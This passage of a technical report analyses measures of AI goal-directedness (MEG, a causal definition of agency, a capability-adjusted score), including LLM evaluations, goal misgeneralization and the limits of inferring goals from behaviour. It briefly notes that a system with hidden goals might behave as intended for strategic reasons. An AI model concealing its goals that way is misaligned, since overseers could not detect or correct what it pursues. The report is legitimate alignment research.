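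The comparison with devices matters for simple reflexes. The mouse that always goes right on the icy floor gets MEG's maximum score for a single choice, but "always go right" is at least as simple an explanation as any goal. A wall-following triangle might also do very well at avoiding walls. Orseau and colleagues accept that someone might describe it as wanting to avoid them, but argue that it stops looking like an agent once one knows the simple rule. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple.

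The result depends on how we weigh the possible explanations before seeing any behaviour. Orseau and colleagues first consider all computable devices and give shorter programs more weight. But a program can contain a planner and a goal, and so behave exactly like an agent. Describing an agent as a device therefore lengthens the description by at most the fixed length of the planner, which limits how strongly any behaviour can favour the agent explanation.

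They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. If agents' planning is exempt from this penalty, the opposite problem arises, because almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They call the resulting probability subjective. However, their method does handle trivial goals, because a utility function that merely lists a system's actions is long and so starts with very little weight.

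### Effort and ability

A mouse may miss the cheese because it doesn't want it very much or because it can't see it well. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that many earlier measures, including MEG, treat goal-directedness as much the same thing as performance and ignore such differences in capability. They define it instead as how far a system uses the capabilities it has towards a goal that someone gives it:

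GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return with these capabilities − random return)

A return is the total reward the system earns. A score of 1 means the system does as well as its capabilities allow, and a score of 0 means it does no better than random choice. A score above 1 would mean someone had underestimated its capabilities.

Two mice that both get the cheese 80% of the time illustrate the difference. One sees perfectly but wanders off in 20% of trials. The other always heads for where it believes the cheese is, but its eyesight is right only 80% of the time. The mouse that wanders off could have succeeded every time, so its score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The short-sighted mouse did as well as its eyesight allowed, so it scores 1.

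Both mice get a MEG score of 0.19 if the model records only where the cheese is. MEG can account for poor eyesight if the model has a separate variable for what the mouse sees. The short-sighted mouse's policy is the only optimal one among policies that depend only on that variable, so its score rises to 0.69. The objection is stronger for limits that are harder to model as observations, such as poor planning.

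Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each task used three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In the information-gathering task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%.

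To measure a model's capability, the researchers separately had it estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. With three blocks, a random pair has an average height of 15 cm and the tallest pair 16.25 cm. If the simulated builder averaged 16.2 cm and the model averaged 15.9 cm, the model would score (15.9 − 15) ÷ (16.2 − 15) = 0.75.

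In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, they knew the heights and only had to name the best division. In another, they also had to build the towers, while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and irrelevant text sometimes interrupted them. In a combined task, they had to measure, plan and build.

No model clearly used its full capabilities on the information-gathering and combined tasks, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so.

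The goal-directedness scores also differed from task performance. No model solved the building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly because they built as well during the larger task as in isolation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent builders in isolation but did no better than the others on the larger task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the information-gathering task, but the results stayed well below what its capabilities allowed.

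These findings depend on the assumption that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If a model is just as careless when it estimates a single height, the researchers will underestimate its capabilities and its score will be too high. Everitt and colleagues checked the rival explanation that models do worse on longer tasks simply because their input contains more text. When they led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation, the models generally still did better than on the full task.

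The score measures only how directed a model is at the goal in its instructions. A model trained to give short answers might take few measurements for the sake of brevity. It would then score low for tower-building despite being strongly directed at keeping its answers short.

Later work shows how hard it can be to tell a failure of ability from a second goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigate grid mazes to a goal square. It chose the best action less often in grids that were larger or had more obstacles. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal.

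But the model also went for useless keys. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key, though some of those moves would have done so by chance. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% in the same mazes without a key. The model might have learnt to value keys, or it might have misjudged whether it needed one. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone often can't settle such questions, and that a system with other goals might behave as intended for strategic reasons.

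### Missing cheese and vague goals

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern outcomes that a system cannot influence. If a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, every strategy is equally good at obtaining cheese, so wandering at random is optimal. They conclude that the definition behind MEG is too permissive, because it makes any system goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

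This is a fair criticism of the informal idea that a system is goal-directed if it behaves as an optimiser would. It doesn't apply to the formula, which gives every mouse in the empty grid a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this but reply that zero is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. The behaviours are equal only in that the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese predicts none of them better than chance. Their reply would work only if MEG scored behaviour relative to the highest score available, which it doesn't.

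Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that falls into the same black hole whichever way it goes. Its score is again zero, because the proof of the zero-score result assumes only that all policies earn the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the result covers this case, because one could say that the mouse's choice affects what happens, although every result is equally good. The score can be positive only if the investigator allows utility functions that treat falling in from the left and from the right as different outcomes. To that extent, they are right that the verdict depends on how someone describes the situation.

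The capability-adjusted measure, which they suggest might handle such cases better, is undefined here because the best return and the random return are equal, so the formula divides zero by zero.

A policy that scores zero in one environment may still pursue a goal in another. In a grid without cheese, a mouse that would run to any cheese it saw and a mouse that would ignore cheese both score zero, so telling them apart requires putting cheese in the grid.

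Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food or something yellow. If the only yellow thing in the grid is the cheese, every policy does as well at getting something yellow as at getting cheese, so MEG must give both goals the same score. When policies can do better at one goal than at another, MEG can give the higher score to a goal that is too narrow. In CliffWorld, the policy that was optimal for four goal squares scored 18.9 for the reward that defined it and 35.4 for the best utility function the neural network found. Anyone who inferred the goal from the highest score would conclude that the system wanted only the nearest squares.

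Rajcic and Søgaard add that real systems influence one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move may depend on what the other will do, and computing such strategies quickly becomes infeasible as the number of options grows. We can still score one mouse by treating the other's settled policy as part of its environment. The score then describes how well the mouse pursues the cheese against that rival, and it could change if the rival's policy changed.

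They conclude that a measure of this kind reflects how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since they follow Dennett in treating goals as tools for prediction. A score can also depend on a model without being arbitrary. Once someone has fixed the environment, the decisions and the target variables, the policy determines a single score. A theorem could fix all three in advance, but a high score would still show only that the system behaves as if it had some goal in the chosen class. It wouldn't show which of the goals that fit equally well is the system's own.

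## Does competence in changed environments imply the causal definition of agency?

Competence implies only part of the causal definition. If a system has low enough regret in environments that call for different actions, it must change its policy between them. But the definition also requires the system to stop responding once its actions have no effects, and no level of competence guarantees this.

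In the mouse example, these requirements determine whether the arrow from the cheese parameter q to the policy r is terminal. The response condition requires r to change with q. The no-effects condition requires r to stop changing with q when the ice makes the mouse's choice irrelevant (p = 0.5).

Theorem 1 of Kenton and colleagues can be read as a necessity theorem. Suppose that a variable can affect U, that its rule is optimal for U in every environment, and that it always breaks ties the same way. Then there must be a terminal edge from U's mechanism to the variable's mechanism. This result doesn't need Assumption 4, which only rules out false positives.

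On this reading, the theorem covers only perfect optimisers. They must make the best choice even in situations that never arise, and no record of performance could confirm that they would. A more useful theorem would cover systems with some regret in a limited set of environments.

### How low regret forces a policy to change

This calculation is original working, not a published result. Let p = 0.75. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.70 when q = 0.9 and 0.30 when q = 0.1. For going left, the two probabilities are swapped. A mouse that goes right with probability r has a regret of 0.4(1 − r) in the first case and 0.4r in the second. If r is the same in both, the two regrets add up to 0.40, so at least one of them is 0.20 or more. A mouse with regret below 0.20 in both cases must therefore change its policy between them.

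The calculation also shows how large the change must be. If regret is at most δ in both cases, r is at least 1 − 2.5δ when q = 0.9 and at most 2.5δ when q = 0.1, so the two values differ by at least 1 − 5δ. A regret limit of 0.05 guarantees a difference of at least 0.75, and a limit of 0.10 guarantees at least 0.50. A limit of 0.20 guarantees no difference, because a mouse that tosses a coin in both cases stays within it.

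Yamin and colleagues' memory theorem gives the same numbers. If a wrong choice loses 0.4, as it does for the mouse, an agent's memory distributions in the two environments must differ by at least 1 − 5δ. Their agent must work out for itself which environment it is in, as the mouse does when it forms habits over many trials.

The regret limit needed to force adaptation depends on how much the change matters. If q fell from 0.9 to only 0.45, left would be better by 0.05. A mouse that always went right would have a regret of 0 before the change and 0.05 after it, so a limit of 0.10 would not force it to adapt. A compromise option can also remove the need to adapt, since Yamin and colleagues point out that one action may serve two environments if it is nearly optimal in both. Suppose the mouse could stay in the middle and eat a crumb worth 0.65. Staying put would have a regret of 0.05 in both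 cases, so only a limit below 0.05 would force the mouse to change its policy.

Each fixed policy has a largest regret across the environments. Competence implies adaptation only if the system's permitted regret is below the smallest of these values.

A limit on average regret can also be enough. If the two values of q are equally common, every fixed policy has an average regret of 0.20, so a mouse with a lower average must behave differently for the two values. The bound of 1 − 5δ still holds in this case, with δ as the average regret. But if q = 0.9 in 95% of the tests, a mouse that always goes right has an average regret of 0.02. Nayebi excludes such lopsided evaluations by requiring each of the two answers to be clearly correct reasonably often.

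### Which changes the premise must cover

Competence in a single environment, however complex, does not imply that a system would adapt if the environment changed. For any policy that performs well there, a possible system follows that policy in every environment, so its policy map is constant. The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues varies the goals but keeps the environment fixed. A system could therefore satisfy the theorem's premise and encode an accurate model of the ice, yet behave the same way after the ice changed.

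Richens and Everitt vary the environment and assume that some changes alter the best policy. A system with zero regret under all their changes therefore can't have a constant policy map. But they keep the utility function fixed, whereas a terminal edge has to start from the utility's mechanism.

In the example of the guesser who says where the cheese is, the cheese's location and the payoff for a correct guess are separate variables. A competent guesser must respond when the cheese moves, but this response doesn't produce a terminal edge, because the location matters only through the payoff. To look for a terminal edge, the experimenter would have to change the payoff rule, for instance by rewarding wrong guesses. A guesser that ignored the new rule and kept naming the more likely side could still have zero regret under every change that Richens and Everitt consider, but the causal definition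 would not count its guess as a decision.

The mouse model avoids this problem because q describes how the mouse's position leads to utility, so moving the cheese changes the utility's mechanism. A theorem about the causal definition would similarly have to include changes to how the system's actions lead to utility.

### When actions have no effects

When p = 0.5, every policy has zero regret, so any behaviour satisfies a limit on regret. Nayebi remarks that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its goals never test. By the same reasoning, a system can perform well and still draw distinctions that make no difference to its goals.

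The mice in the next table, also original examples, illustrate the problem. The default mouse picks the better side and goes right if the sides are equally good. The cheese-facing mouse also picks the better side, but when p = 0.5 it goes to the side where the cheese usually is. The contrary mouse picks the worse side and goes right if the sides are equally good. If q = 0.5, all three go right.

| | Default mouse | Cheese-facing mouse | Contrary mouse |
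|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | right | right | left |
| p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | left | left | right |
| p = 0.5, q = 0.9 | right | right | right |
| p = 0.5, q = 0.1 | right | left | right |
| Largest regret | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Is the arrow from q to r terminal? | yes | no | yes |

The default mouse and the cheese-facing mouse are both optimal in every environment. But the cheese-facing mouse still responds to q when its choice has no effect, so the arrow from q to r isn't terminal. The arrow from p to r isn't terminal either, because the mouse ignores p when q = 0.5. Algorithm 2 therefore finds no agent.

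Any competent system has a possible counterpart that follows the same policy wherever its actions matter but responds to q where they don't. The counterpart has the same regret in every environment, yet it fails the no-effects condition. So no premise about regret alone can imply the causal definition, however strictly it limits regret and however many environments it covers.

People can behave like the cheese-facing mouse. Suppose a voter learns that nobody will count her ballot, but still votes for the party whose policies she prefers. If the election result is the only utility in the model, her vote isn't a decision. She may also value expressing her opinion, in which case the model has left out one of her utilities, but we don't need an extra utility to explain the mouse's behaviour.

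Tie-breaking can also add a goal. Suppose an optimal mouse tries to end up on the right whenever q = 0.5, when both sides are equally likely to have cheese. It then responds to p even though its position doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese. The arrow from p to r becomes terminal, and Algorithm 2 labels the mouse's position as a utility alongside the cheese. This label is reasonable because the mouse does prefer the right-hand square in a tie, but the preference can't be detected from how often it finds cheese.

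### Can we expect consistent tie-breaking?

Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent breaks ties by one fixed order of preference (Assumption 3). This excludes the cheese-facing mouse, which, when p = 0.5, picks right if q = 0.9 and left if q = 0.1. A fixed order would make it pick the same side in both cases.

A system gains nothing by breaking ties consistently, so the no-effects condition comes from Assumption 3, not from competence. To prove that two competent systems have matching memory states, Nayebi must similarly assume that neither system remembers more than the tests require.

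Kenton and colleagues call the assumptions other than Assumption 1 more benign, but they don't test whether trained systems satisfy Assumption 3. That question is still open, and the answer may depend on the kind of training.

The first case is a mouse that learns from scratch in each environment and notices only its own moves and whether it gets the cheese. When p = 0.5, it gets the cheese half the time whichever way it goes and whatever q is. Its experience gives it no information about q, so the distribution of habits it might form can't depend on q. This mouse meets the no-effects condition even if chance determines which habits it forms.

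The result could change if the experimenter removed the effects of the mouse's choice in another way, by always placing the mouse in the right-hand square. The mouse would then get the cheese in 90% of trials when q = 0.9 and in 10% when q = 0.1. If each success strengthened whatever move came before it, the mouse would probably form stronger habits when q = 0.9. Its policy would then respond to q even though its choice didn't affect whether it got the cheese.

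Another problem arises if a network reads p and q before it moves but was trained only on values of p above 0.6. The rule "go where the cheese usually is" would have been perfect in training. Nothing would have discouraged the network from following it when p = 0.5, so the network might well behave like the cheese-facing mouse. Training on values of p on both sides of 0.5 would at least teach the network to reverse its response to q as p crosses 0.5, though it might still respond slightly to q at exactly that point.

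Assumption 3 is also stronger than necessary. The no-effects condition would follow if a system's policy depended on the environment only through how much better one option is than another. A soft-optimal mouse, which favours better options without always choosing them, has such a policy. When p = 0.5, its options are equally good, so it goes each way half the time whatever q is. A theorem with this weaker assumption could cover imperfect systems, but someone would still have to show that training produces systems that satisfy it.

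Competence does guarantee a weaker version of the no-effects condition. Suppose the mouse's regret is at most δ, with δ below 0.20, in all four environments where p is 0.75 or 0.25 and q is 0.9 or 0.1. When p = 0.75, raising q from 0.1 to 0.9 must increase the probability that the mouse goes right by at least 1 − 5δ. When p = 0.25, the same change must decrease that probability by at least 1 − 5δ. The mouse's response to the cheese therefore reverses when the effect of its choice reverses. This fits the informal idea that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different consequences, and the cheese-facing mouse is an agent in that sense.

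Even this result requires environments where the effect of the choice reverses. If the ice only weakens the effect, so that p never falls below 0.5, heading for the likelier side is always optimal, so a competent mouse can ignore the ice.

### Exact and thresholded tests

Algorithm 1 counts any difference between two distributions, however small, as a response. This makes the response condition very easy to meet and the no-effects condition very hard. A mouse that goes right 51% of the time when q = 0.9 and 49% of the time when q = 0.1 meets the response condition, although its regret is 0.196 in both cases, barely better than tossing a coin. But if an otherwise optimal mouse goes right 50.1% of the time in one experiment with p = 0.5 and 50% in another, it fails the no-effects condition, so its choice doesn't count as a decision.

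Exact tests are also impractical because an experimenter can only estimate r. Suppose she watches 100 trials for each value of q, and the mouse goes right with probability 0.5 throughout. Her two estimates will differ by chance about 94% of the time. If she ignored differences of 0.2 or less, chance differences would exceed her threshold only about 0.4% of the time. But a single apparent response violates the no-effects condition, and over 100 independent comparisons the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 31%. She might therefore miss a real agent unless she ran more trials.

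A threshold makes the response condition only slightly harder to prove. Low regret forces the policies to differ by at least 1 − 5δ, which exceeds 0.2 whenever the regret δ is below 0.16. The no-effects condition still can't be proved, because low regret never guarantees that a response is small. When p = 0.5, the cheese-facing mouse's probability of going right changes from 1 to 0, the largest change possible, so a threshold that ignores small accidental responses doesn't help.

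Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithm 1 returns the correct graph when it is given exact distributions. A version with thresholds would need its own proof, and its output could depend on the threshold the experimenter chose.

### Is the argument circular?

Richens and Everitt define adaptation as competently pursuing goals in a changed environment, which they measure by regret, so a theorem that assumed competence in changed environments and concluded that the system adapts would only repeat its premise. The response condition is different because it requires a change of policy, not good performance. But proving that competence implies the response condition takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

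Richens and colleagues have a stronger basis for their warning that assuming low regret under interventions comes close to assuming a causal world model. They cite Richens and Everitt's theorem, which has a substantial proof. A premise can be equivalent to a conclusion without being obviously so.

Richens and Everitt give two reasons why their result is surprising. First, one could compute the best policies from how a single variable, the utility, responds to interventions, yet one can recover from those policies the causal relations among all the variables that influence utility. Second, learning to cope with new environments seems to be a different problem from learning a causal model. Neither reason applies to the step from low regret to a changed policy. The premise and conclusion of that step are both about the policy, and it is unsurprising that a system must act differently to do well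 where different actions are best.

One reply is that an unsurprising implication can still be useful. Richens and colleagues argue that assuming competence is more defensible than assuming a world model, because one can measure competence. The same argument applies here. Suppose an observer never sees which way the mouse tries to go, but knows that p = 0.75 and counts how often the mouse gets the cheese. If the mouse succeeds in 65% of trials both when q = 0.9 and when q = 0.1, its regret is 0.05 each time. The observer can infer that the mouse's probability of trying to go right changed by 0.75.

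The implication also sets a minimum on how much performance is lost by avoiding adaptation. A mouse whose policy never changes must have a regret of at least 0.20 for one of the two values of q. For a real system, a similar calculation could show how much performance a developer would lose by keeping the system's policy fixed.

This reply is convincing for the response condition. It doesn't help with the no-effects condition, which would add more to the premise but doesn't follow from it. Adding Assumption 3 completes the proof but makes the circularity worse, because in an environment where actions have no effects, consistent tie-breaking means that the policy doesn't respond to anything, which the theorem was supposed to show.

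### Adapting in the wrong direction

The converse also fails, because the contrary mouse meets the causal definition without being competent. It has the highest possible regret whenever its choice matters. But its policy responds to q when its choice matters and doesn't respond when p = 0.5, so Algorithm 1 gives it the same graph as the default mouse. Algorithm 2 then classifies its choice as a decision and the cheese as its utility.

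Theorem 1 doesn't cover this mouse, because Assumption 2 requires agents to maximise their utility. One could also argue that the contrary mouse is an agent whose goal is to avoid the cheese. The algorithm would then correctly identify the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as something the mouse cares about. Its only error would be to conclude that the mouse wants the cheese.

That defence doesn't work for every incompetent system. Suppose another mouse faces the four environments where p is 0.75 or 0.25 and q is 0.9 or 0.1. It goes right when p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, and left in the other three. It also goes right whenever the sides are equally good. It makes the best choice in three of the four environments and the worst when p = 0.25 and q = 0.1, so it neither consistently seeks the cheese nor consistently avoids it. Yet its policy responds to q when p = 0.75 but not when p = 0.5,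 so the arrow from q to r is terminal.

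## Does competence imply a high goal-directedness score?

Competence implies a high score if someone specifies the goal in advance, but the implication is almost trivial. In a fixed environment whose state the system can see, a policy's MEG for a known utility function depends only on its expected utility, so a theorem deriving a high score from competence would only convert one measure of performance into another.

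### Why only expected utility matters

This result follows from Theorem 5.1 of MacDermott and colleagues, which shows that the maximum entropy policies in a Markov decision process are the soft-optimal ones. They don't state the result themselves, and the derivation below is original to this report.

Soft value iteration gives each state s a value V(s) and each option d in that state a value Q(s, d). Q is the utility earned at the current step plus the average of V over the states that may come next. The log probability that the model policy m assigns to an option is

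log m(d | s) = β × (Q(s, d) − V(s)).

On average, each decision therefore contributes β times the utility earned at that step, plus β times the change in V between the current state and the next. When we add up the decisions in an episode, the value of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. Only the total utility and the value of the starting state remain. The policy can't affect where it starts, so

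MEG(π) = max over β of [ β × EU(π) − C(β) ],

where EU(π) is the policy's expected utility. C(β) is β times the average value of the starting state, minus the sum of log k over all decisions. It depends on the environment, the utility function and β, but not on the policy, so any two policies with the same expected utility get the same score.

The algorithm for computing MEG supports the same conclusion. MacDermott and colleagues show that, as β increases, the model's predictions improve at a rate equal to the actual policy's expected utility minus the model policy's. At β = 0 the improvement over chance is zero for every policy, so two policies with equal expected utility have the same improvement at every value of β.

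A mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time on each side scores 0.19, as before. A second mouse always succeeds when the cheese is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. It also scores 0.19, because the best model policy gives the same probability to every move towards the cheese, and 80% of the second mouse's moves are in that direction. The second mouse's behaviour is more regular, but the hypothesis that it wants cheese doesn't explain why it does better on the left.

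The derivation also covers partly observed environments if the policy can depend on everything the system has observed so far, because each history can then serve as a state. It doesn't cover systems that forget part of their history.

Someone who knows the environment could therefore calculate the score from the system's average utility without seeing any of its actions. In this setting, Everitt and colleagues are exactly right that MEG measures performance.

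Estimating the score from a limited number of episodes introduces error. MacDermott and colleagues suggest averaging over recorded episodes and call the estimate unbiased. This is true for any one model policy, but choosing the best β after seeing the data biases the estimate upwards. A mouse that tosses a coin has a true score of zero, yet its estimated score after ten trials is 0.05 on average. More trials would reduce the error, and a wider choice of utility functions would probably increase it.

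### What performance guarantees

For each value of β, the expression in square brackets is a straight line when plotted against expected utility. At each expected utility, MEG is the height of the highest line, and these heights form a curve, g. The curve is zero at the expected utility of the uniformly random policy and rises on both sides. So if a system's expected utility is at least u, and u is above the random level, its score is at least g(u).

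This result has the form of a necessity theorem and does well on three of the four tests for a conclusion. It applies to a network with fixed weights, it covers imperfect systems, and random policies lack the property. But the conclusion adds nothing to the premise. Above the random level, each score corresponds to exactly one expected utility, so "scores at least g(u)" and "earns at least u" are the same claim on different scales.

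The new scale does reflect how rare success is. Suppose that the system makes one choice and a fraction b of its options work. If it succeeds with probability s, its score is

g(s) = s log(s / b) + (1 − s) log((1 − s) / (1 − b)).

| Share of options that work | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 100% | 0.11 |
| 1 in 2 | 80% | 0.19 |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 0.49 |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 0.43 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 4.18 |

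Low regret alone can't guarantee a high score, because the score also depends on how hard the task is. A perfect system scores only log(10/9), or about 0.11, on a task where nine options in ten work. A system that fails four times out of five scores about four times as much on a task where only one option in a hundred works. The theorem would therefore also have to specify how hard the tasks are.

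The premise must also require better performance than chance. If nine options in ten work, a random policy succeeds 90% of the time, so it meets a threshold of "at least 80%" but scores zero. A system that succeeds exactly 80% of the time scores 0.04, but only because MEG also gives positive scores to systems that do worse than chance. This might explain why the CliffWorld scores rose slightly when the policy became almost completely random, since a policy that heads along the cliff edge and often slips could earn less than one that moves at random.

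Long tasks raise the score too, because the contributions of separate decisions add up. A mouse that makes 10,000 independent two-way choices and gets 51% of them right scores 2.0, while a perfect mouse with one such choice scores 0.69. Dividing by the maximum possible score would correct for length, giving the two mice 0.0003 and 1. But a perfect system would still get only 0.05 of the maximum on an easy task where nine of ten options work.

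The capability-adjusted measure proposed by Everitt and colleagues avoids both problems, but competence implies a high score on it just as directly. The best return that a system could achieve with its capabilities is never higher than the best return that any system could achieve. Its score is therefore at least

(actual return − random return) / (best possible return − random return).

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on a two-way choice has a goal-directedness score of at least 0.9. But a score that high doesn't imply 95% success, because a short-sighted mouse can score 1 while succeeding only 80% of the time. A high score therefore doesn't just restate competence, although the proof that competence implies a high score takes only one line.

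### When nobody specifies the goal

If the utility function is unknown, a competent system still scores at least g(u), provided the class of candidate functions includes the one used to test it. But another function in the class may fit the system's behaviour better.

The two mice with 80% success show how this can happen. Suppose the target variables are whether the mouse gets the cheese and where it ends up. The first mouse still scores 0.19. The second scores 0.36, because the hypothesis that it wants cheese but also likes the left-hand square accounts for its pattern of mistakes. Testing the mice only on how often they get the cheese would not reveal this difference. However, these target variables together reveal every move, so a mouse that always goes right would also get the maximum score.

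A system can also score highly for a goal it doesn't have. Suppose a mouse always goes right, and the cheese is on the right in 99% of trials. The mouse scores 0.64 for cheese, out of a maximum of 0.69, without looking at where the cheese is. Its score for ending up on the right, which is the better explanation of its behavior, is 0.69, only 0.05 higher. If the cheese were always on the right, the two scores would be equal.

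*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the general problem as a shift from training environments, almost none of which distinguish the true goal from a proxy, to deployment environments, almost all of which do. If the cheese moved to the left in 99% of trials, the always-right mouse would get it only 1% of the time. Its score for cheese would be −0.64 on the signed version of MEG, and its score for position would still be 0.69.

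### Nearly identical policies

MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can have arbitrarily different scores if they act differently in the starting state and so spend their time in different parts of the environment.

For example, suppose a mouse first chooses between two rooms. Each room has ten junctions with two ways to go, and the mouse gets the cheese only if it turns the correct way at all ten. Two mice know the left-hand room perfectly and turn at random at every junction in the right-hand room, but one always enters the left-hand room and the other always enters the right-hand room. The one that goes left always gets the cheese and scores 10 log 2, or 6.93. (The choice of room adds nothing, because the cheese is equally available in both.) The one that goes right gets the cheese once in 1,024 episodes, as often as the random policy, so it scores zero, and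 the gap between the two scores would grow without limit as junctions were added.

For a known utility function, such a jump in the score always comes with a jump in performance. It doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the mouse that goes right isn't competent. But the score isn't a lasting property of the system. If the experimenter locked the left-hand door, the first mouse's score would also fall to zero, even though the mouse hadn't changed.

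Policies with similar expected utilities usually have similar scores, but the score is more sensitive to small changes in utility when a policy is nearly perfect. In the two-way task, a drop in success rate from 80% to 79% lowers the score by 0.014, while a drop from 100% to 99% lowers it by 0.056.

### Scoring under interventions

MacDermott and colleagues call this lack of generalisation MEG's main drawback, and suggest that scoring a system under interventions might fix it. A true goal should still predict the system's behaviour when the environment changes, whereas a spurious goal predicts it only in some environments, perhaps because it correlates with the true goal there. MacDermott and colleagues leave this extension to future work, and nobody appears to have published one since.

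In one simple version, which is again original to this report, we draw an environment at random, tell the system which one it is in, and score the whole setup as a single decision problem. The next table applies this to the mouse on the icy floor, using the four environments in which p is 0.75 or 0.25 and q is 0.9 or 0.1. The scores are signed, and a negative score means worse than chance.

| Mouse | Score for cheese when p = 0.75 and q = 0.9 | Score for cheese over all four environments | Decision under the causal definition? |
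|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 0.69 | 0 | no |
| Default mouse | 0.69 | 0.69 | yes |
| Cheese-facing mouse | 0.69 | 0.69 | no |
| Contrary mouse | −0.69 | −0.69 | yes |
| Picks the better side in three of the four | 0.69 | 0.13 | yes |

The always-right mouse no longer gets credit for a habit that happened to lead it to the cheese. Interventions can also distinguish a mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. In a single environment, the default mouse scores at least as highly for its position as for cheese. Over all four environments, it ends up on the right half the time, as a random mouse would, so its score for position falls to zero.

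But this version of MEG has the same weakness as the original. The combined problem is still a decision problem with a known utility function, so the score depends only on expected utility, averaged over the four environments. If the mouse's average regret is at most 0.05, its score must be at least 0.32. This lower bound falls to zero at an average regret of 0.20, the same point at which competence stops guaranteeing that the mouse adapts. Scoring under interventions strengthens the conclusion, but only because the premise requires competence in more environments.

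The scores also conflict with the causal definition. Adding environments with p = 0.5 wouldn't distinguish the default mouse from the cheese-facing mouse, because MEG doesn't depend on what a system does when its actions have no effects. This is why competence can imply a high interventional score even when it can't imply that a system satisfies the causal definition.

### Which interventions, and what a low score means

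The choice of interventions determines which goals the score can distinguish. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would run after a replacement piece of cheese, and whether it would still go for cheese it could eat only later. They raise these questions as difficulties for measuring goals, but each also describes an experiment that would distinguish two candidate goals.

Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an experimenter with enough freedom to design environments can in principle identify a system's goal completely. The result assumes that the system observes everything, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models.

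When a system generalises imperfectly, a low interventional score is ambiguous. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies what an observer can infer about a system that maximises a known utility according to its own causal model of the world. Even when that model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in training, the system's behaviour in training may not determine what it would do after an intervention.

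In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. Two causal models, A and B, make identical predictions about both treatments in training. Suppose all the patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Under model A, treatment 1 now works for 20% of patients and treatment 2 for 80%. Under model B, treatment 1 works for 80% and treatment 2 for 40%. An AI that cares only about its patients' health could therefore choose the worse treatment because it had learnt the wrong model. Its interventional score for health would fall, even though its goal had not changed. Telling it about the drug wouldn't necessarily help, because it could still be wrong about the drug's effects.

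Bellot and colleagues prove exact conditions under which an observer can rule out some of the system's choices. Ruling out choices is easier if the intervention creates a situation that was common in training, or if the system has learnt the effects of its decisions in several environments. If the system knows that something about a variable has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out any choice.

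Uncertainty about the goal further widens the range of possible behaviour. In the medical example, the second treatment could look worse to the AI than the first by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the AI instead pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the intended measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates health, the limit rises to 0.64. A theorem about interventional scores would need to assume something about the system's beliefs or directly require competence under the interventions, in which case the conclusion again follows immediately.

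Recent experiments change environments and score the results, though not with MEG. Arghal and colleagues generated 300 grids of different sizes and wall densities and compared the model's choices with the optimal policy before and after each change to a grid. They measured how often its moves were optimal, how random they were, and how far its distribution of moves was from the optimal one. Reflecting a grid or swapping its start and goal would expose a model that simply headed for one corner, but wouldn't show whether a model was pursuing the goal square or something that always moved with it. They also tested grids with useless keys, which were a better test for a rival goal because the key and the goal were in different places.

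*MAP* (2026) moves the target object without warning at a random point in the task, then measures how far the success rate falls and how many extra steps the agent takes. It also records how often the agent looks in at least one other place after the move. This last measure can detect failed searches, which MEG for a known utility function misses because an agent that searches and fails gets no more utility than one that gives up.

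## Do these criteria detect internal structure or only behaviour?

The causal definition and MEG detect only behaviour. They give the same result for any two systems that behave alike under every intervention considered, even if one plans and the other looks up its answers. A theorem with either criterion as its conclusion would therefore show how a competent system behaves, but not how it works out what to do.

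### Why systems that behave alike get the same verdict

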